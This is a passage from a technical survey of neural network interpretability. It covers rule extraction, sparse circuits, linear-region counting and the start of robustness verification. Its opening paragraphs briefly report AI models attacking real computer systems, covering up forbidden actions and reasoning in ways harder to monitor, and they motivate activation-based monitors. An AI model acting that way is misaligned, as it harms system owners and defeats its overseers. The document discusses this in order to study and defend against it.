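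By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at several levels of detail. This brings the team much closer to DeepMind's position, but Lindsey presents the change mainly as a response to what current models do.

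One reason is that investigators want to know what models were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read a model's activations directly.

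## Rule extraction: from decision trees to rules for attention

Rule extraction, which is older than most of the methods covered so far, tries to replace a trained network with rules that a person can read, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain, predict heart disease". This is more ambitious than monitoring a model's activations, which can reveal a problem without explaining the computation behind it. If the rules always gave the same answers as the network, anyone could check them line by line or use them instead of the network.

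Researchers often judge extracted rules by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two programs can give the same answers through different computations.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

Some early extraction methods derived rules from the weights by treating each hidden neuron as a switch and listing the combinations of inputs that turn it on. A neuron that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 yes-or-no inputs are on needs 184,756 rules if every rule has to name a specific set of ten inputs.

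In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik described an alternative called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree using only the network's answers, not its weights. Each internal node tests a condition, the result determines the next node, and each end point, or leaf, gives an answer.

The program first runs the network on all the training examples and uses its answers as the labels. It starts with a tree that has only one leaf, then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a new test. To choose the leaf, it computes

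$$\text{reach}\times(1-\text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 10% of the inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05. The program expands it before a leaf that receives 40% and matches the network on 90%, which scores 0.04.

Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, because every test splits the remaining examples. TREPAN can make more examples by drawing a random value for each feature, subject to the conditions that lead to the leaf, and running the network on the result. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. A test can take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", which describes the neuron above in one line. A branch ends when nearly all its examples have the same label, and in the experiments a tree could have at most 15 tests.

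Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a neural network, on four data sets with 13 to 64 features and networks with at most 40 hidden neurons. Its trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. At recognizing protein-coding DNA, the network was 94.1% accurate and the TREPAN tree 91.4%. C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data, was 90.3% accurate and needed 155 tests on average, compared with 10 for TREPAN.

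TREPAN is poorly suited to images. If it sampled each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels independently, the new examples would look like random speckle, and we would learn little from the network's outputs on them about how it classifies digits. A rule that tests one pixel's brightness also isn't very meaningful.

### A decision tree for MNIST

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests that look at the whole image. Each internal node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, with one weight per pixel, and a constant $b_i$. For an image $x$, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

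$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used in linear probes and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more decisive. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability $P_\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$. Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits, $Q_\ell$, which is the same for every image.

Because the branches are probabilities, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. With $T_k$ as the target probability for digit $k$, training reduces

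$$L(x)=-\sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\sum_k T_k\log Q_{\ell,k}.$$

Frosst and Hinton also penalized nodes that sent almost every image the same way, since training otherwise tended to get stuck.

To transfer knowledge from a network to the tree, they trained the tree on a mix of the true labels and the network's predictions, a method known as distillation. The true label of a messy 3 only identifies it as a 3. The network might give it a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 25% chance of being an 8, so the tree can also learn which digits look alike.

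The convolutional network classified 99.21% of the MNIST test images correctly. A tree with eight levels of tests reached at most 94.45% when it learned from the true labels alone, about what Greydanus reported for logistic regression. When it also learned from the network's predictions, it reached 96.76%. This closed about half the gap, but the tree still made roughly four times as many errors as the network.

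To explain one answer, a person follows the most probable path and looks at its eight filters. Some filters are easy to understand. In a smaller, four-level tree, one node receives mostly 3s and 8s, and its filter detects the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. The full eight-level tree has 255 filters and about 203,000 parameters, three quarters as many as the two-layer digit classifier described earlier, but the tree is easier to read because only a few of its decisions apply to any one image.

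Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network. This avoids the problem of faithfulness, since the filters on the path determine the tree's answer. Those filters are a much less reliable explanation of the network. Given their accuracies, the tree and the network must disagree on at least 2.45% of the test images, and even where they agree, the tree works differently by design.

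The distilled tree can also lose more accuracy than it does on MNIST. On a data set of capital letters described by simple numerical measurements, an ensemble of networks reached 95.9%, while the distilled tree reached 81.0%.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Rules for text have to be of a different kind, because text varies in length. Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. A finite automaton works similarly but has only a limited number of states. To check whether a string contains an even number of a's, for example, an automaton needs two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every a.

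*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the classical algorithm L\* to extract automata. L\* requires answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, with a counterexample if it doesn't. Running the network answers the first kind, but no one can run it on every possible string to answer the second.

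Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's hidden states, starting with all of them in one group. Whenever the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, so they split a group and continued.

For networks trained on random languages that need a ten-state automaton, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states. They agreed with the networks on more than 99% of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which split the range of each hidden unit in two, often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

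The results on balanced brackets were less clear-cut. The rule is simply that every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket, but an automaton has to track how many brackets are open, so it needs another state for each extra level of nesting. Each counterexample raised the depth that the extracted automaton could handle by one. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

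The search soon exposed a more serious flaw in a network trained to recognize simple email addresses. The network was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. The algorithm never found a good automaton for this network within the time limit. The one it proposed after about three minutes had 134 states and did hardly better than chance on the training strings.

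### When the rules become too long to read

In a *WIRED* interview published in December 2018, a year after the soft decision tree paper, Geoffrey Hinton argued against demanding explanations for neural networks' decisions. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

TREPAN's results show a weakness in this argument: simple rules can exist without anyone having found them. On the DNA task, TREPAN used a network to find a tree with 10 tests that did better than one with 155. Hinton's broader point holds up better. His own tree lost accuracy on MNIST and much more on letters, and recognizing a pedestrian in a street is far harder than either task.

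The length of the rules depends on their form. A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs more than a million leaves to decide whether an even number of 20 switches are on, while an automaton needs two states. For language, no known form of rule gives a short, complete description. With the vocabulary of 151,670 tokens mentioned earlier, even a table of the probability of each token given the previous one would have 23 billion entries, and it would ignore everything before that previous token.

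*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a method for extracting decision trees from networks in polynomial time. It is faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries because it also uses the network's internal activations. It assumes, roughly, that these activations represent the tree's paths linearly. The method can help find a small tree if one exists, but a better algorithm doesn't help if no small tree describes the network's behaviour.

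Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, extended automaton extraction to transformers in theory. A weighted automaton has numbers on its transitions, so it can give every text a probability instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Their method takes a transformer with one attention layer and rewrites the attention as a recurrent computation that keeps running totals for the numerator and denominator of the softmax. These totals depend on the last token's query, so a network that reads from left to right would need separate totals for every token that might come last.

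The next step is to build a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. The table's rank, the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others, is the number of states the automaton needs. If a model gives a string of $n$ a's the probability $(1/2)^{n+1}$, each row is half the one above it, so the rank is 1 and the automaton needs only one state.

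With a real vocabulary of 151,670 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table has about $5\times10^{20}$ entries. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't apply the method to real transformers because of the table's size, so its accuracy hasn't been measured on a model of any size. They propose checking the result by comparing samples of a model's text with a known automaton, but the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the length of the text.

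### Rules for attention heads

A more modest goal is to extract rules for one part of a transformer at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They described each head's inputs and outputs using SAE features, then looked for rules that predict when an output feature is active.

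They used the weights to calculate two kinds of score. The value score $v_k$ is high if attending to a token with input feature $k$ activates the output feature. The attention score $s_{qk}$ is high if a token with feature $q$ attends strongly to tokens with feature $k$. Apart from SAE errors, the activation of the output feature at token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,v_k\Big),\qquad a_{ti}\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{q,k}f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,s_{qk}\Big),$$

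where $f_k(x_i)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at token $i$. This covers how the head chooses where to attend, which attribution graphs leave out.

If both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule in which the output feature is active at a token with feature $q$ if feature $k$ appeared earlier, whatever comes in between. One first-layer feature follows the rule "If … then" and is active at "then" in a sentence like "If that's his attitude, then". Its value score for "If" is 0.139, and the attention score between "then" and "If" is 0.132.

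An absence rule describes something that switches a feature off. Another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, except those that contain "twitter". Its rule is "://" followed later by "com", with a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. The exception arises because "com" attends even more strongly to "twitter", with an attention score of 0.097, and "twitter" has a value score of −0.007.

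The effect comes mostly from competition for attention. Suppose "://" and "twitter" are equally strong, no other token receives attention, and the feature strengths multiply the attention scores by 100. Softmax then gives "twitter" 86% of the attention. This reduces the signal to the output feature by about 91%, even though the value score of "twitter" is almost zero.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a few, including one for a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. An attention head can count by dividing its attention between the repeated word and a fixed token, such as the one that marks the start of the text. If the fixed token and each occurrence of "games" have the same attention score, one occurrence gets half of the attention, two together get two thirds, and three get three quarters.

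The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which form about 604 million possible pairs, too many to search exhaustively. For each output feature, the researchers instead took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their effect on a small set of examples. They predicted that the output feature would be active whenever at least one of the chosen pairs was present.

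About 100 skip-gram rules per feature described a majority of the features well. In later layers, the fit was generally worse and features needed more rules. Absence rules were already common in the first layer, where they appeared in more than a quarter of features according to the paper's abstract and more than a third according to its introduction. They became more common in later layers. To test whether these rules were real, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the beginning of texts. The first-layer features became less active with each copy.

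One advantage of calculating rules from the weights is that this can reveal absence rules. People who look only at the texts that activate a feature most would usually miss these rules, because nothing suppressed the feature in those texts.

However, the test of the skip-gram rules was fairly easy. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all, so it included few near misses. The study of neuron visualization had a similar weakness. The rules are also only as clear as the features they mention, which correspond to tokens in the first layer but need their own descriptions in later layers. The method also doesn't cover the MLP blocks between attention layers.

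The total number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues used a dictionary of 2,048 output features for each. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads alone would need about 29 million rules. That is fewer than the model's 124 million parameters, but still too many for anyone to read. The rules are more useful for looking up a particular feature.

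### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can train a model that is simple enough to read instead of simplifying a finished one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

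They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

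The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it is close to a rule that a programmer might write. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which kind of closing mark the model predicts.

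Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests that long lists could fool the model by lowering the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The complete model did often fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

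The explanation predicted an error on inputs outside the original task, and the error also appeared in models that weren't trained to be sparse. This is much stronger evidence than the size of the circuit.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently, but scattered zeros waste much of that capacity. Gao and colleagues also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way, but suggest that sparse models as capable as GPT-3 might be possible.

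Another option is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", which are simple maps between the two models' activations at each layer. The bridges are trained so that a computation can start in one model, finish in the other, and still predict text well. A researcher can then change an understandable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the ordinary model. In a four-layer model, changing the node for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to use a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are extracting circuits from existing models and making sparse training more efficient.

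Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), an automated system used a language model to write a short description of when each weight matters, then checked it on new data. Unlike the circuit experiments, the system considered all the text the models were trained on. It explained 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% of the weights in two ordinary ones.

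### Circuits that pruning can create

In 2026, a researcher repeated the circuit experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks. The circuits looked easy to understand, but some didn't match what the complete models were doing.

The clearest example was a nonsense task. The model should continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home, …" with "she". The researcher instead searched for a circuit that continues with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

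This can happen because removing a component also removes its effect on the others. Suppose three components contribute 3, −1 and −4 to the score for a word, for a total of −2, and the model rarely chooses that word. Removing only the last component raises the total to 2. A search over thousands of components has many chances to create behaviour this way.

The circuits could also generalize differently from the model. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". A circuit can get this right by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The researcher ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where both strategies work. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun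 a probability close to zero.

Normalization contributed to the problem. Removing most components shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. When the researcher kept the original divisors, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

These experiments set the removed components to zero, while OpenAI's set them to their average activations, which may create fewer false circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked a few of their circuits by hand and in the complete models. The successful prediction about long lists would be hard to explain if the bracket circuit were an accident. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which every supposedly irrelevant component takes a value from another random text. A search could include a similar test by removing a different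 random set of components each time, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

The same concern applies to any circuit that researchers test by replacing everything else with averages, including the 200 neurons for verb agreement in Llama. This kind of error is less likely for those neurons, because Arora and colleagues ranked them by their contributions in the intact model instead of searching for a combination that gave the right answers.

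## Counting linear regions: what the number says about a network

A ReLU classifier divides its input space into parts, called linear regions, and computes its scores in each region with a single linear formula. Together, the regions and their formulas are an exact set of rules for the classifier, so no rule extraction is needed. Researchers have counted linear regions for over a decade, mostly in the hope that the number measures how complicated a function a network can compute.

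### Lines on a sheet of paper

If a network has two inputs, every possible input is a point on a plane. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ and applies ReLU. The sum is zero along a straight line, so the neuron is off on one side and active on the other.

One neuron therefore cuts the sheet into two regions. A second line that crosses the first adds two more, a third that crosses both adds three, and a fourth adds four, which makes 11. In general, one layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs has at most

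$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. For two inputs, this gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions with four neurons and 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 with eight.

Within a region, the same neurons stay active. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be matrices that keep the values of the active neurons in each hidden layer and replace the others with zero. The two-layer digit classifier from the start of this report then computes

$$z=W_3D_2\big(W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3.$$

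Only $x$ varies inside the region, so the network is linear there. Crossing a boundary changes an entry of $D_1$ or $D_2$. These entries are the on-or-off states that exact verifiers branch on.

A second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because the neuron's input follows a different formula on the other side. A bent boundary can pass through more regions than a straight one, so a deep network can have more regions than a shallow one with the same number of neurons.

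### How depth multiplies regions

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) gave an early proof that the difference can be large. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the result with a construction that resembles folding paper. Two neurons and a subtraction can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

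which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. The inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3, so the next layer can't distinguish them.

Four neurons can do this for two inputs at once, which folds a 2-by-2 square into a single unit square. A second layer of four neurons then divides the folded square with four lines into 11 regions. Unfolding the square gives four copies of this pattern, or 44 regions in total.

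For $L$ hidden layers with $n_1,\dots,n_L$ neurons, each at least as wide as the number of inputs $d$, the construction shows that the maximum is at least

$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor\frac{n_l}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{j}.$$

The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down. The table below compares this with a single layer for two inputs.

| Neurons in total | All in one layer (at most) | In layers of four (can reach at least) |
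|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 44 |
| 20 | 211 | 2,816 |
| 40 | 821 | 2,883,584 |

Montúfar and colleagues used the number of regions to measure a model's flexibility, and concluded that deep networks have exponentially more flexibility per parameter than shallow ones. This offered an explanation for why deep networks worked so well. Researchers also applied the idea to other architectures. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), for example, uses the maximum number of regions to measure the expressive power of convolutional networks.

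But the count overstates the network's flexibility, because most of the regions are copies. The network in the last row has only 192 weights and biases in its hidden layers, too few to set the formula separately for each of its 2.9 million regions. Montúfar and colleagues acknowledged this rigidity and suggested it might help deep networks generalize.

The advantage of depth also depends on having few inputs. Each neuron has two states, so no network with $N$ neurons can have more than $2^N$ regions. A single layer of 512 neurons can reach $2^{512}$ regions when its inputs are the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The two-layer digit classifier also has 512 hidden neurons, so splitting them into two layers can't raise the maximum.

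### What ordinary networks do

Reaching millions of regions with 40 neurons takes carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a known construction for a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from $3n+4$ neurons, for example 1,024 teeth from 34 neurons. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, the number of linear pieces dropped sharply. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their regions persist under any sufficiently small change to the weights. Both statements are true because "sufficiently small" can mean much smaller than 0.1.

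Hanin and Rolnick then asked how many regions a network has when its weights are random, as they are before training. They proved that the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons, however the neurons are divided into layers. A neuron adds a boundary each time its input crosses the threshold where it turns on. It adds many boundaries only if its input crosses that threshold many times, which requires very steep or closely coordinated weights. Random weights are rarely either, so a typical neuron adds only a few.

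In experiments on MNIST, the number of linear regions along a line through an all-zero image and a random training image started out almost equal to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, but never moved far from its starting value.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the result to more dimensions. They counted activation regions, in which the same neurons are active. Two neighbouring activation regions can share a formula, so there are always at least as many of them as linear regions. For $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, with $N$ at least as large as $d$, the average number per unit of volume is at most

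$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!}.$$

Depth doesn't appear in this bound, although it can affect the constant $T$, which depends on how steep the neurons' responses are and how tightly their biases cluster.

On flat slices through the MNIST input space, the number of regions started at about $N^2/2$, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. A single layer of 60 neurons would have at most 1,831, whereas the folding construction could reach 2.1 million with the same three layers. The number again changed little during 20 passes through the training data. It also stayed near its initial value when Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to memorize random data, a task on which extra regions should help.

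The theorem doesn't guarantee this stability, because training could in principle increase $T$. The evidence for it comes from experiments on small trained networks. These results still undermine the original explanation, because the networks didn't have the exponential number of regions that the explanation requires.

The networks in the line experiments reached 95% to 98% accuracy on MNIST, but their region counts stayed close to those of untrained networks. The count is therefore nearly useless for telling whether a network has learned to recognize digits. It mostly reflects the number of neurons, which is already clear from the architecture.

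### Two ways to define a count for transformers

A standard transformer has no linear regions to count, because softmax, normalization and smooth activation functions such as SwiGLU and GELU keep it from being piecewise linear. Two theoretical papers from 2026 replace the transformer, in different ways, with something that has linear regions.

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, use tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking the maximum plays the role of addition. The connection to softmax comes from the formula

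$$\tau\log\!\left(e^{a/\tau}+e^{b/\tau}\right)\to\max(a,b)\quad\text{as }\tau\to0.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ falls, softmax puts more weight on the highest score. In the limit, each attention head attends to only one token, which is called hard attention.

If the keys of $N$ tokens are fixed, one head divides the possible query vectors into at most $N$ regions, one for each token that could win. A second head divides the same space differently, and overlaying the two maps can give up to $N^2$ regions. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, Su and Liu prove that the maximum grows in proportion to

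$$N^{HL}$$

as the context gets longer, provided that $H$ is smaller than the width $d$ of the residual stream. With more heads, the exponent stops growing at $(d-1)L$. For a hard-attention model with the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, doubling the context would multiply the maximum by roughly $2^{144}$, or about $10^{43}$.

Besides hard attention, this result assumes ReLU in the MLP blocks, no normalization, and a rescaling of the value vectors that standard transformers don't use. It also assumes that only one token's vector varies while the keys of the context stay fixed. If all the tokens varied together, queries and keys would both change, and the boundaries in the full input space would generally be curved.

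Su and Liu also work out how much of this survives with ordinary softmax. The token with the highest score is the same at every temperature, so the map of winners carries over exactly. If the winning score leads every other by at least $\delta$, the head's output differs from that of hard attention by at most

$$D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the winner's value vector and any other. The difference can never exceed $D$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the expression is below one. With the usual scaling of the scores, $\tau$ is 1. For a context of a million tokens, the winner then needs a lead of about 13.8, which gives it a million times the weight of any other token. The approximation is therefore hardest to justify for long contexts, where the theorem gives the largest counts.

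Some heads also work by spreading their attention. For instance, the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse models relies on a head that averages a signal over many tokens, which a head that attends to only one token can't do.

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, keep softmax, so their transformers have no linear regions of their own. They instead credit an architecture with the regions of any piecewise linear function it can approximate as closely as desired on any bounded set of inputs.

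They get these functions from maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions. Attention can approximate a maximum by using the same numbers as scores and as values. For the numbers 1 and 3, ordinary softmax gives a weighted average of 2.76, and multiplying the scores by 5 raises this to 2.9999. Three transformer layers are enough to imitate one maxout layer. For $D$ layers, an even number of tokens $T$, and one output number per token, their theorem implies a maximum of at least

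$$(2T-1)^{\frac{T}{2}\left(\lfloor D/3\rfloor-1\right)}.$$

This grows exponentially with depth and even faster with context length, because $T$ also appears in the exponent. But the architecture has to grow with the context. For 1,000 tokens, it needs a residual stream about a million numbers wide and about a million attention heads in every layer, compared with 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Gu and colleagues also assume ReLU in the MLP blocks, no normalization, and softmax scores that can be made as sharp as necessary.

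Like the 2014 result, both theorems concern how many regions some choice of weights could produce. Neither paper counts regions in a trained model, and Su and Liu leave the effects of training to future work. The MNIST experiments are a good reason not to assume that ordinary training comes close to the maximum.

### From region counts to reasoning

Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) argue in *Reasoning in Large Language Models* that when a token attends to more of the context, the next MLP block receives an input with more dimensions. The block can then divide its input space into more regions and approximate more complicated functions, which might improve reasoning.

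They counted regions only in toy networks that learned a sine wave. In Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they instead counted attention links with a weight above 0.1. They put one to ten worked examples before each of about 300 questions that the models had answered incorrectly. The more the number of links in the last layer increased, the more likely the new answer was to be correct.

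This correlation involves attention patterns but not region counts, and the connection between the two is weak. In the theorem behind the argument, every token with a positive weight counts, and softmax gives every visible token a positive weight. The threshold of 0.1 avoids this problem, but because a head's weights sum to one, no more than nine tokens can exceed it, and a head that attends equally to 20 tokens has no links.

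Cosentino and Shekkizhar also tried random tokens and shuffled text in place of the examples. The number of links rose less or fell, but the 8-billion-parameter model still answered about 40% of the questions correctly. It had originally got all of them wrong, so any change to the prompt gave it another chance to get them right. The paper reports no comparison between the links and a simpler predictor, such as the probability the model assigns to its own answer, so it doesn't show that the links add information.

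### Regions with labels

Ma and Wolfinger (2026) point out in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that counting regions doesn't by itself make a model interpretable. They try to give each region a meaning instead.

The last step of a language model is a natural place to start. It divides the possible final vectors into exact regions even if the rest of the model is smooth, because each vector gives some token the highest score. With $w_j$ as the vector that produces token $j$'s score, and no bias terms, the token with the highest score is also the one that minimizes

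$$\left\lVert z-\tfrac12w_j\right\rVert^2-\tfrac14\lVert w_j\rVert^2.$$

Expanding the square gives $\lVert z\rVert^2-w_j\cdot z$, so this is the same rule in geometric form. Ma and Wolfinger use the geometry to define a "domination score", which is meant to detect that "animal" is a broader concept than "dog". For tokens $j$ and $k$, it simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\left(w_j\cdot w_k-\lVert w_k\rVert^2\right).$$

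After subtracting a baseline for random tokens, the score identified 73% of the animals and 88% of the plants in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, compared with about 51% in a random control. It beat an earlier geometric method in seven of eight comparisons. But the formula is so close to an ordinary dot product between two token vectors that comparing the score with the dot product would have been more informative.

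The "Geometric Lens" labels regions in the middle of the model. In theory, this involves first replacing the smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations. In practice, the method is simpler and just runs a token's vector from a middle layer through the remaining layers, with the token attending only to itself. The label is the token the model then predicts.

The Geometric Lens was tested on misleading prompts. One describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks for the city where the Louvre is. The answer is still Paris, but the models usually named Marseille or Lyon. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer at most 2% of the time on three sets of such questions, about Paris, London and Berlin. Reading layer 20 with the Geometric Lens gave the right answer 13%, 28% and 36% of the time. The logit lens, which applies the model's last matrix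 directly to the middle layer, gave it 7%, 19% and 1% of the time. In every combination of the four models and three cities, the Geometric Lens was the best method or tied for best.

The lens has an advantage over a simpler measure on trained language models, but this isn't evidence for the theory of regions. Someone could invent the lens without knowing what a linear region is, and using it requires neither a count nor a piecewise linear approximation. Ma and Wolfinger used layer 20 for every model, based on what they had seen in Phi-2. They haven't yet tested whether changing a vector's region changes the model's behaviour as its label would predict.

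### Stable regions

Another approach ignores the formulas and looks for areas in which the model's output barely changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's residual stream after the first layer. If the two vectors are $A$ and $B$, they ran the first prompt again with

$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$

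in place of $A$, using 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final vector moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For pairs like this, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret the stretches where the output hardly changed as stable regions and suggest that similar prompts share a region.

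They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was almost absent in models with random weights, and it became sharper with training and in larger models. Stable regions therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, which the MNIST region counts could not do.

They also seem to be much larger than linear regions. Qwen2 doesn't have linear regions in the strict sense, so Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer changed sign between the two prompts. Hundreds or thousands did, while the output jumped only once. If the same is true of linear regions in general, most of their boundaries make little difference to what a network does, and counting them all gives those boundaries too much weight.

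Stable regions might also explain why attribution patching often fails in the residual stream. If the output is flat around the original activation but jumps farther away, the gradient will be close to zero and the predicted effect will be much too small. Sharper jumps should make this worse. In the *RelP* experiments, attribution patching did much worse on Qwen2 7B than on Qwen2 0.5B, which fits this explanation.

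Gemma doesn't fit so well. Janiak and colleagues saw similar jumps in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but describe Gemma as a notable exception. The gradient still did badly on Gemma 2 2B.

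## Exact verification and bound propagation: from ReLU networks to attention

A count of linear regions covers the whole input space, but someone who wants to prove that a classifier is reliable usually cares about a small part of it. Suppose a digit classifier correctly labels an image $x_0$ as a 7. A robustness certificate proves that it will also label every sufficiently similar image as a 7. "Sufficiently similar" usually means that no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius $\varepsilon$. For every other digit $j$, the proof has to show that the margin

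$$m_j(x)=z_7(x)-z_j(x)$$

is positive for all $x$ with $\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$, where the double bars stand for the largest change in any single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.1 lets each pixel move by a tenth of the range from black to white.

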